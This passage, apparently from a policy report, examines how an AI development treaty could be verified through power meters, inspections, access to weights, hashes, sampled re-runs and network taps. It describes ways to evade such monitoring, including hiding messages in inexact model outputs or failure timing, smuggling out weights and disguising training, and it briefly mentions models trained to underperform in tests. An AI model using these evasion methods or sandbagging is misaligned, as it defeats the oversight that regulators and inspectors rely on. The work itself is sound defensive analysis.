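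The method needs at least two meter readings a second. On simulated data, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, but wrongly reported training in 1 per cent of other five-minute periods. A day contains 288 such periods, so a site with no training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this version raised three false alarms in total. Operators can disguise the rhythm, but the most effective disguises make training much more expensive.

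These results are better than predicted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which judged that identifying workloads from power use would probably be difficult. But they come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues have not compared its representation of ordinary AI use with real measurements. The program also detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other software with a similar cycle can trigger it. Some permitted uses of existing models, such as running them on a large batch of test questions, might also trigger it.

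Small runs are another problem. The simulated training run used about 90 per cent of the site's computing power. The program treated several smaller runs, each using a little over 1 per cent of the power, as normal background. At a site with 5,000 H100s, a run of that size would use about 60 chips and could reach 10^22 FLOP in two days. A run that the November draft requires states to report could therefore go unnoticed.

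An outside observer can learn less from network traffic. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. The observer would see only occasional transfers, such as the download of a data set. A commercial site that supposedly serves millions of users should have steady outside traffic, so a quiet connection might be suspicious. A military cluster may have no outside connection at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but someone would have to enter the site to install them.

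Power readings can also expose secrets. The rhythm of power use depends partly on the model's size and on how the operator divides the work among chips, and a rising load might show that an army was preparing an operation. The host could ask for a meter that reports only whether it has detected training, but both sides would then have to trust the meter.

### A military cluster under suspicion

In a hypothetical case, the United States suspects China of running banned training on a military cluster. The cluster is inside an army base and contains 5,000 chips as powerful as H100s. China has declared it but labelled it sensitive, so no foreign inspectors work inside. At the speeds MIRI assumes, a training run there could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in just over half an hour and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days. China agrees to a challenge inspection, which it could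 have vetoed. The November draft has no list of shielding measures, so in this example both sides follow the CWC's list.

The inspectors first ask to watch the exits and put a meter on the hall's electricity supply. China may keep them away from the rest of the base and insist that the meter measure only the hall. Searches at the exits can show whether anyone is taking chips away, but not whether someone sent a copy of the model to another site before the inspectors arrived.

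Next, the team asks to count the chips. China covers the racks except for the serial numbers and cables, and hides the name of the unit that uses the chips. If the serial numbers match the register, no declared chips are missing. The inspectors can also see from the cables that all 5,000 chips can work together. They still do not know what the chips are doing, or whether the base has a second hall.

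The inspectors then ask for several hours of power readings while the machines do their normal work. China may withhold the readings and release only the result. If the readings show no repeating pattern, a large training run is probably not under way at that moment. But the operator could have saved a checkpoint and paused the run when the Council ordered the inspection, planning to resume it later. If the readings do show a pattern, China can reply that the cluster is simulating airflow over an aircraft, which also involves repeating the same steps.

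The inspectors ask what the job is, and China answers that it is classified. Article VII lists workload declarations as a possible method but does not specify whether a sensitive site must make them. Under the CWC's rules, China would have to try to offer other evidence, such as the list of jobs with their names removed or a technical check that revealed only a yes or no. The November draft does not require this, so the inspectors may leave without knowing whether the job is training or how many FLOP it has used.

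The inspectors also ask for the past six months of electricity records. If each chip and its cooling use about a kilowatt, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280 megawatt-hours. The cluster uses that much every 2.3 days at full power, so inspectors could use the records to rule out such a run only if the cluster had been almost idle. China has a legitimate reason to withhold the records, because they would show when its army was busy.

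The last request is to switch the cluster off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for states that do not trust chip monitoring, in which inspectors from a rival state confirm that the hardware has no power. Its other option is full visibility into workloads, which the Chinese army wanted to avoid. Switching the cluster off reveals almost nothing and is easy to check, but China would lose the use of 5,000 chips and could veto the CTB's order. Even if China complied, the inspectors would not know whether a banned run had finished the month before.

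### Special treatment as a refuge for cheating

Critics of lighter access can argue that a government planning a banned run would put it wherever foreign inspectors see least. One sensitive hall of 5,000 chips would be enough for such a run. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover all capacity large enough to violate an agreement. A regime whose inspectors can barely examine a military cluster does not meet that standard, whatever the cluster is used for.

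MIRI accepts part of this objection. Scher and colleagues write that someone must still verify that sensitive data centres are not being used for dangerous work, and they expect the Council's members to arrange this with the owners through the CTB. Their concern that the agreement might be "viewed as unfair" is well founded, because states with large military clusters would benefit most from lighter access, and the United States and China would also control the body that grants it. A country whose chips all belonged to commercial firms would face the full inspections.

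Equal access for everyone would probably fail. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. If they are right, the governments whose membership matters most might refuse to sign a treaty that opened every military hall to foreign inspectors.

It would be better to allow lighter access only at data centres with physical limits on their hardware. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, a limit inspectors could check without seeing any code. Its example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else.

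That group would be too large for MIRI's thresholds. If the chips were H100s, it could reach 10^22 FLOP in 22 hours and 10^24 FLOP in about three months. Smaller groups would take longer, but they would be less useful for permitted work that needs many chips at once. The limits would need regular revision, because researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections. Still, an army could keep its work secret by accepting the limits, and offering the same terms to commercial data centres would remove much of the unfairness.

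## Access to model weights, code and training data

Chip counts and power readings can suggest that a data centre is training a model, but not what the model will be able to do or whether its developer is using a forbidden method. Both MIRI drafts therefore give the inspecting body access to the code, data and model for declared training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The risk to the developer depends on whether inspectors can only read this material or also copy it and take it away.

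### What inspectors may read and remove

In each draft, Article IV covers training and Article XIII covers tests of finished models. The table compares these articles in the November text by Scher and colleagues and the September text in *If Anyone Builds It*.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the report before a run | All training code and a FLOP estimate | All training code, all training data and a FLOP estimate |
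| Access to data | Supervised and logged, with protection against copying | The same |
| Place of review | Not specified | The training site, or "secure mechanisms" that the CTB approves |
| Removing storage devices or data | No rule | Forbidden to inspectors |
| Check on training methods | None in the article | Inspectors confirm that every method is on an approved list |
| Checkpoints | The state provides them on request, including the final model | The same |
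| Place of tests | ISIA facilities or monitored clusters | CTB facilities or monitored clusters |
| Other states' access to the model | Only if the owner agrees | The same |

Both drafts require a company to get permission for a training run. The inspecting body can refuse if it doesn't see enough of the data, so a company that hides something risks losing the run. However, a company can keep a method secret by never using it in a run above 10^22 FLOP.

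The September draft protects data better than code. ISIA staff look at the data under supervision, but the code is part of the report that the state sends to the agency, so a copy probably leaves the building at the outset. The November draft improves on this by letting inspectors review both at the training site, although the article doesn't specify whether the developer or the CTB chooses between a visit and a "secure mechanism". According to the commentary, the rules on data are meant to protect personal and health records, classified material, trade secrets and banking data.

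Only the November draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data, but it does not restrict what they bring in. Taken literally, the ban would stop an inspector who arrived with a phone from taking it home. A device left behind could also be dangerous. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. A clearer rule would require inspectors to leave their own devices at the door and work on computers that both sides have examined.

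A ban on removing devices does not stop inspectors from remembering what they learn. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a training method. The November draft requires inspectors to read the code closely, since they must confirm that it uses only approved methods. Developers must also report small changes they make during a run, which would show inspectors what problems the engineers met and how they solved them.

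Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, so that each person sees only the part of a secret that they need. A developer could show different inspectors different parts of the code, but an inspector might recognise a forbidden method only after seeing how the parts fit together. Protection against the most capable states could also require limits on travel and communication. Those would be hard to impose on inspectors, whose job is to travel between rival companies and report what they find.

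The list of approved methods should gradually reduce this problem. Above 10^22 FLOP, companies could use only methods the CTB already knew, and the agreement would restrict research into better ones. The code would still contain valuable settings and engineering shortcuts, but fewer methods unknown outside the company.

### Whether the clauses fit together

Under the November draft, an inspector may not carry a model out of the building, but the state must hand over the same model if the CTB asks for it. A copy can therefore leave only through an official channel, where the developer can encrypt it and record who receives it. This protects the developer against a dishonest inspector, but not against a break-in at the CTB.

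It is also unclear whether "provide checkpoints" means handing over a copy. Article XIII lets CTB officials test models at monitored clusters, which would include the developer's own data centre. No copy would have to leave the data centre if the developer could satisfy a request by loading the checkpoint on its own machines and giving the officials access, but the CTB would need a copy if it chose to test the model at its own facilities.

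The November draft also requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives, which is hard to reconcile with Article XIII's protection against other member states.

The duty to hand over checkpoints matters most for models that already exist. Article II of the November draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. A post-training run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP is legal, but it needs the same report and approval as a new run of that size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the data. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token therefore reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 billion tokens, a small fraction of the data used to train a leading model.

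A company that updated its best model in this way would have to provide the updated model on request, and that model would contain nearly everything in the original. The CTB could therefore acquire some of the most capable models in the world through a clause that seems to be about modest new ones.

The leak of a new model would usually do less harm. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. They also count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have weights that anyone can download, so leaking another copy would make no difference. The main danger is the leak of older models that their owners have kept private. The drafters could deal with most of this danger by adding that the CTB may test such models only on their owners' premises.

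### How large the files are

A file's size affects how easily someone can steal it. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. A widely used rule of thumb from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so

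N = √(C / 120).

Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision and one byte at 8-bit precision. The table also shows how long it takes to copy each file over a fast office line of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and over a 25 Gbit/s connection. The November draft treats separate machines as parts of one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 Gbit/s.

| Model | Parameters | File size | Copying time at 1 Gbit/s | Copying time at 25 Gbit/s |
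|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10^22 FLOP, 16-bit | 9.1 billion | 18 GB | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Run of 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | 91 billion | 183 GB | 24 minutes | 1 minute |
| Trillion-parameter model, 8-bit | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB (1 TB) | 2.2 hours | 5 minutes |

Model weights, code and training data would all fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The ban on removing storage devices is therefore worthwhile, but guards could enforce it only with thorough searches.

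The estimates for the first two rows could be much too high or much too low. Many developers train smaller models on far more data than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With 200 tokens per parameter, the largest legal run would produce a file of only 58 GB. Other models store many more parameters than they use for any one token, so their files are larger than the formula predicts.

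RAND assumes that the size of leading models, which can reach terabytes, makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The new models that the drafts allow are only 20 to 200 gigabytes, so their size protects them much less, and a transfer lasting a few minutes could easily pass for ordinary traffic.

The training data is harder to steal but also harder to inspect. By the same rule, a run of 10^22 FLOP uses about 180 billion tokens. RAND estimates that three words make about four tokens, so this is about 137 billion words. An inspector reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,000 years. Inspectors would therefore need software to search for forbidden material, which makes supervision harder. An escort can easily watch someone read a page, but would need to understand a search program to know whether it was also collecting patients' names. It would be safer if the inspectors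 wrote the program, the host examined it and both sides watched it run.

### Levels of access to a model

Inspectors don't necessarily need a copy of a model to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside experts whom companies invite to test models before release. Treaty inspectors would have the same technical options. The last row of the table, a full copy of the model, goes beyond these three levels.

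| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Whether the model readily shows a dangerous ability | Little beyond the answers |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability of each possible next token and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data | A more reliable upper limit on its abilities | Its size and parts of its design; ways around its safeguards |
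| White-box | Also examine and change its internal activity in full, and fine-tune it towards goals of their choice | Hidden abilities or behaviour that questions miss | Possibly some of the weights, by reconstruction |
| Full copy | All of this at any time, without the developer | The same, with no need to trust the developer's equipment | Everything |

Black-box access would be a weak way to find out whether the FLOP thresholds are still low enough, which is the purpose Article XIII gives. Checking the thresholds requires a good estimate of what a model could do in the worst case. A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, because its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluators can ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, but they would have to trust that the developer had supplied the right version and had not trained it to perform badly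 in tests.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence because evaluators can train away the model's refusals. Access to the model's internal activity adds more evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 research in which interfering directly with a model's internal workings revealed abilities that questioning the model had not. Their paper reviews such work and contains no new experiments, and some of the research it draws on used models with public weights. The review still gives good reason to think that an inspectorate limited to questions would sometimes declare a dangerous model safe.

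More access can reveal more secrets, but under the MIRI drafts some of these leaks would give inspectors little new information. For example, outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from token probabilities, but the inspectors would already have read the training code that contains the design. A more serious concern is that someone could reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do even white-box tests through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

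The case for a full copy is therefore mostly about trust. Evaluators who work on the developer's machines may worry that the developer is watching their tests and will train its next model to pass them, or that it has swapped the model for a less dangerous one. They may also want to test the model again later. Scher and colleagues warn that someone could discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better, so the CTB would need to repeat its tests for years.

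A treaty could meet most of these needs without a transfer. It could require the developer to keep each tested model in a sealed part of its own data centre and let inspectors confirm with a digital fingerprint (a hash) that nobody had altered it. The evaluators' questions would also need protection, perhaps on a machine that neither side could open alone.

On-site access would also need a minimum duration, which Article XIII lacks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. A company that controlled the building could exploit the lack of a minimum by offering generous technical access for a very short time.

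### What security the copies would need

If the CTB holds weights, it will need to protect them at least as well as their owners do. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of protection |
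|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, with all copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Access only through software that resists copying; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
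| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, intensive vetting, shielded equipment |

One of the 38 routes is an additional, less secure copy of the data. A checkpoint at the CTB would be such a copy unless the CTB was as secure as the developer. Even if it was, a thief would have two places to try. If each place had a 5 per cent chance of theft every year, the yearly chance of losing the model would rise from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. The CTB would also keep many companies' models together, so a single break-in could expose them all.

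SL3 is the lowest level that would make sense, because RAND designed it to stop insiders and many of the CTB's staff would come from rival countries. SL3 might be enough for a collection of small, harmless models. If the collection included the best private models, it would attract the most capable intelligence agencies, and the CTB would need SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief with the weights could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

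*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard puts the weights in an enclave, a small inner network in a single building that runs only tested and approved code. Its connections are too slow for anyone to send the weights out unnoticed, so large transfers must go by encrypted disk. Sending a checkpoint to the CTB would mean driving the disk there. The task force behind the standard wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

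The limit on outgoing data protects small models less than large ones. If all the connections together allow 250,000 bits a second, a thief needs about a year to extract a 1 TB model, but only ten weeks for the 183 GB model and a week for the 18 GB one. That speed is still more than enough for a test in which the model answers in writing. Recordings of a model's internal activity are much larger, so inspectors would have to analyse them inside the enclave and take out only their conclusions.

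Staff are probably a greater obstacle than equipment. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its people well enough for SL5 without a government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme, which would cover personnel security, to help American companies reach that level. The CTB could not rely on such a programme, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept staff vetted only by the other. SL5 already requires two people for critical operations. The CTB could require two people from different countries to approve every action, but a government could still pressure its own citizens for information.

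The CTB would also need a host country. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate domestically. A host with a capable intelligence service would worry some other countries, but a host without one might struggle to defend the building.

These difficulties are a reason to leave the weights with the developer. Some developers may have weaker security than a well-run CTB, but giving the CTB a copy would not make the original any safer. The CTB would do more good by spending the money on helping developers build secure rooms for its inspectors.

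### A power that already exists in EU law

The European Union's AI Act already lets officials demand this kind of access to general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the law, if the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. When requesting access, the Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Companies that refuse face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

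Article 92 mentions only connections for querying the model and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detailed rules of July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. Under them, access can extend to the weights, the computers that host the model and everything else the company's own employees can reach. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. These powers amount to at least white-box access. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may take away a copy of the weights, a question that MIRI's "provide checkpoints" also leaves open.

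MIRI requires a record of who has looked at the training data, to deter theft, whereas the European Commission may order a company to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's evaluators, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A log that protects the company's secrets can also reveal the evaluators' tests, but without one the company might never find out that an evaluator had copied something. A treaty could satisfy both sides with an encrypted log that could be opened only during an investigation of a suspected leak, and only with both sides' consent.

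artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires authorities to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. Article IV of the November MIRI draft requires "robust security practices" but does not limit collection to what is necessary or set a date for deleting checkpoints. A deletion rule would be especially useful because a collection that grew every year would become a more attractive target.

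The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their business ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months and check their security arrangements before appointing them. The company can object in writing if it thinks an expert is not independent, but it has no veto.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may obstruct the AI Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic features of their systems are secret. The July regulation partly addresses this. When the Commission is considering a fine, it can require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. Treaty inspectors could use the same procedure for training code.

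*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act's broader approach as giving more sensitive information to fewer people, under confidentiality. Authorities receive the most detail, companies that build on a model receive less, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Under a treaty, two or three inspectors could likewise read the code on site, while the CTB would receive only their findings on methods and FLOP, and other members would learn only whether the run was legal.

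The European precedent is a weaker guide to whether companies would trust treaty inspectors. A company that found the Commission's demands intolerable could stop offering its model in the EU and continue training elsewhere. Under a worldwide treaty, it could not avoid inspection by moving, and some of the inspectors seeking access to its weights would work for a rival government.

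## Technical checks that reveal only a limited answer

Several researchers want machines to inspect the code, because human inspectors cannot forget what they have read. Sealed equipment would examine the secret material and release only an agreed answer, such as whether a training run had stayed below a FLOP limit. Nuclear arms-control researchers call such equipment an information barrier and have worked on the idea for about three decades.

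### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Suppose two countries have agreed to dismantle some of their warheads, and one presents a closed container that supposedly holds a warhead. The inspectors are not allowed to open it, because the design is secret. They are also not allowed to measure its radiation freely, because plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detailed record of them would reveal the material's composition and give clues about the layers around it.

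An information barrier is a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria and turns on a green or red light, and the box erases the measurement. The computer may check for general properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium, or look for a match with a stored recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A match is harder to fake, since a plain lump of plutonium could pass the general test, but the inspectors must first be sure that the reference warhead was real.

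Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can keep choosing new questions. Ten questions like "is it more than this much?" can narrow a number down to about a thousandth of its original range. The two sides therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

Trust in the box is a bigger problem. The host may fear that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green. A common remedy is to build several identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. The host keeps the used box, since it might still contain secrets.

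This works only if dismantling a box reveals any tampering. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, cites research on how a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The sabotage adds no circuits, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect it. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have failed to build mutually trusted electronics for anything beyond extremely simple chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

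A barrier for AI would have to do far more than compare two radiation readings, so it would need much more complicated chips. Most of the AI proposals try to avoid this problem by letting each side rely on its own equipment and check the other's.

### Committing to weights and logs

The simplest building block is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file, or to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who gives inspectors the hash of a checkpoint has committed to that checkpoint without showing it. A year later, a sealed machine can recompute the hash from the file to confirm that nobody has swapped the file.

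For a training run, the developer would hash the code, the data, the log of jobs and a series of checkpoints. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which software built into each chip would save the weights from time to time and send their hashes to a server the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later pick some chips and compare their logs with the developer's account of the run. The review rates the proposal as still needing research and development.

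Hashes reveal very little, although their number and timing may show when a site is busy. An inspector could also hash every well-known public model and look for matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

The main weakness is that a hash shows only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it. A state could write a false log and commit to it the same day. It could also commit to a true log and later claim that a disk failure had destroyed it. Under Cankaya's rules, a developer that cannot produce a record has failed the check. This is harsh on an honest operator whose disk fails, but without it, falsely claiming to have lost the files would be the easiest way to cheat.

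### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can check whether a log is true by repeating some of the work. To check a segment of training, their machine needs the checkpoint from the start of the segment, the data, the code and the settings. It performs the same steps and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end. To check a deployed model, it needs the weights and a user's request, and it compares its answer with the recorded one. The output is a match or a mismatch for each segment.

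Repeating everything would need as much computing power as the original work, so inspectors would choose segments at random after the developer had committed to the log. As with visits to a sample of buildings at a chemical site, the chance of success follows from simple probability. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run k of them, the probability of catching at least one is

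P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 300, the probability that they miss every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a huge data centre as for a small one. Rarer cheating needs more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

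If China used 1 per cent of the hypothetical 5,000-chip military cluster for a hidden run, the run would take about 230 days to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who re-ran 300 segments a month would almost certainly detect it by then. A short run on the whole cluster would be harder to detect. It would reach the threshold in 2.3 days, which is only 0.6 per cent of a year's log, and 300 checks spread over the year would have about an 85 per cent chance of catching it.

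Cankaya argues that an 85 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that wants to cheat without being found out. Such a state will refrain if the probability of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught is greater than the expected gain. But 85 per cent might not deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage from one hidden run.

The calculation mainly assumes that the log contains all the computing that took place. Inspectors choose their sample from the log, so they can never pick a job that the operator left out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests closing this gap with "compute accounting". Inspectors work out how much computing the site's chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and see whether enough is left over for a violation. This requires an accurate count of the chips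 and a good estimate of how efficiently they run.

The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample and that a re-run exposes every false segment. If it exposed only 80 per cent of them, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 95 to 91 per cent. An operator might evade detection far more often by designing code and data that reproduce perfectly but serve a hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues list testing for such code and data as an unsolved problem.

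Honest work can also fail to reproduce exactly. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips change the order depending, for example, on how many requests they are handling at once. If inspectors accept near matches, the operator can use the tolerance to hide messages in a model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full load, that comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

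Experiments in 2026 solved much of this problem for deployed models. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several well-known models on Nvidia chips with unmodified software. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, the software, the number format, the division of the model among chips and the number of simultaneous requests were the same. Most of these stay fixed while a model is in use, so an operator would have to log only one extra number per step, the count of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added up partial results in whatever order they arrived.

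Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of the calculation on four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors might not need the same hardware as the operator. Most of these tests covered parts of one small model, but he also checked a complete pass through it.

When exact repetition is impossible, inspectors can still use an approximate method effectively. In *DiFR* (2025), both sides use the same random numbers when the model picks each word, so an honest re-run gives almost the same text. This method detected even subtle changes to a model's set-up, but the tests left out a common way of speeding up models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one corrects it.

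Reproducible training is further behind. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab has helped make one kind, reinforcement learning, fully reproducible. The paper concludes that exact repetition for large models is an engineering problem, solvable at some cost. But treaties would mostly limit large training runs, which involve thousands of chips and occasional hardware failures, so inspectors most need a demonstration at that scale.

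### A cluster both sides trust

The machine that repeats the work needs the weights, code and data in readable form. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The developer would send in its secrets, the inspectors would send in their secret tests, and only the results would come out. This would protect both sides, but it would also gather many companies' secrets in one building, as the CTB's collection of checkpoints would.

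Cankaya's system overview avoids this by putting a small audit cluster, perhaps only three racks of servers, inside the developer's own data centre. No confidential data would leave the site, even in encrypted form. A check would have five steps:

1. The inspectors send in the hashes of the records they have chosen, over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The developer supplies the records behind those hashes.
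3. At least three separate computers check the records against the hashes and re-run the work. The developer's side trusts one of them, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each computer runs screening programs to decide whether the work was permitted.
5. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. Both sides receive the same message.

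The message may contain only the hashes that the inspectors already had if the records are in order, but it may point to the suspicious record if something is wrong. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because a rigged computer cannot release anything on its own. They only have to inspect simple parts together, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal from one fibre into two.

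Each computer also needs powerful AI chips for the re-run, and those are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya's design therefore gives them the inputs of a calculation but not the answer that the developer has claimed. A separate, very simple device compares the chips' answer with the developer's. A sabotaged AI chip could not just return the claimed answer, because it would not have received that answer.

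This arrangement could ease the worst confidentiality problem in the November MIRI draft, the close reading of training code. A screening program, rather than a foreign engineer, could look for unapproved methods. The program would be hard to write because the same method can be coded in many ways. Harack and colleagues leave negotiators to decide whether people should step in when automatic checks give an unclear answer. If people do step in, the secrets in those cases will be exposed to them.

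Some information would leak even if everything worked. The inspectors' computer could deliberately give a wrong verdict, and the resulting silence would send one bit of information outside. Cankaya suggests an agreed allowance for such faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it. A small allowance matters because a single bit can tell a rival whether a company has adopted a particular technique.

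A state that wanted to defeat the audit could look for a flaw that all three computers share, so the computers should have different designs and suppliers. The state could also dismiss a mismatch as a malfunction. Cankaya acknowledges that this excuse will sometimes be true, and that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every software bug as a violation. He leaves to future work the procedure for telling malfunctions from violations.

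### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies whatever passes along a cable, giving inspectors an independent record so they don't have to rely on the operator's own log. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data centre, on either its external or internal links.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives the most detailed design, which puts a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer stores the traffic itself. A glass splitter gives the developer a copy of the signal that the inspectors receive, so the developer can compute the same hashes and confirm that the inspectors got nothing else. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to feed the matching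 traffic into a secure facility for checking.

A cheating operator might hide messages in the fields that computers attach to each packet of data, such as sequence numbers. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Either side could abuse the numbers if it picked them alone, so each side commits to a number of its own before both reveal them, and a simple calculation combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and sends them on at fixed intervals, because the gaps between packets could carry a code.

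After these measures, the largest remaining leak is the tolerance for inexact answers from the AI model. An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the exact moment each answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day this way. Sending out a 1 TB model would take millions of years, but a short instruction or a password could easily get out.

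A more serious limitation is that the gateway records only what enters and leaves a cluster, not what happens inside. An operator could train a forbidden model, keep it in the building and send out only its outputs. Taps on the internal cables would help, but those cables carry far more data. The design also depends on guards and sensors to stop data from leaving by radio, through the power line or in somebody's pocket.

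Nobody has yet tested the gateway as hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, but those devices were designed on the assumption that everyone trusts their owner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

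Two other techniques could expose work that never passes through a tap. In one, inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the machine returns them in time, its memory had no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the disks. Experiments are at an early stage.

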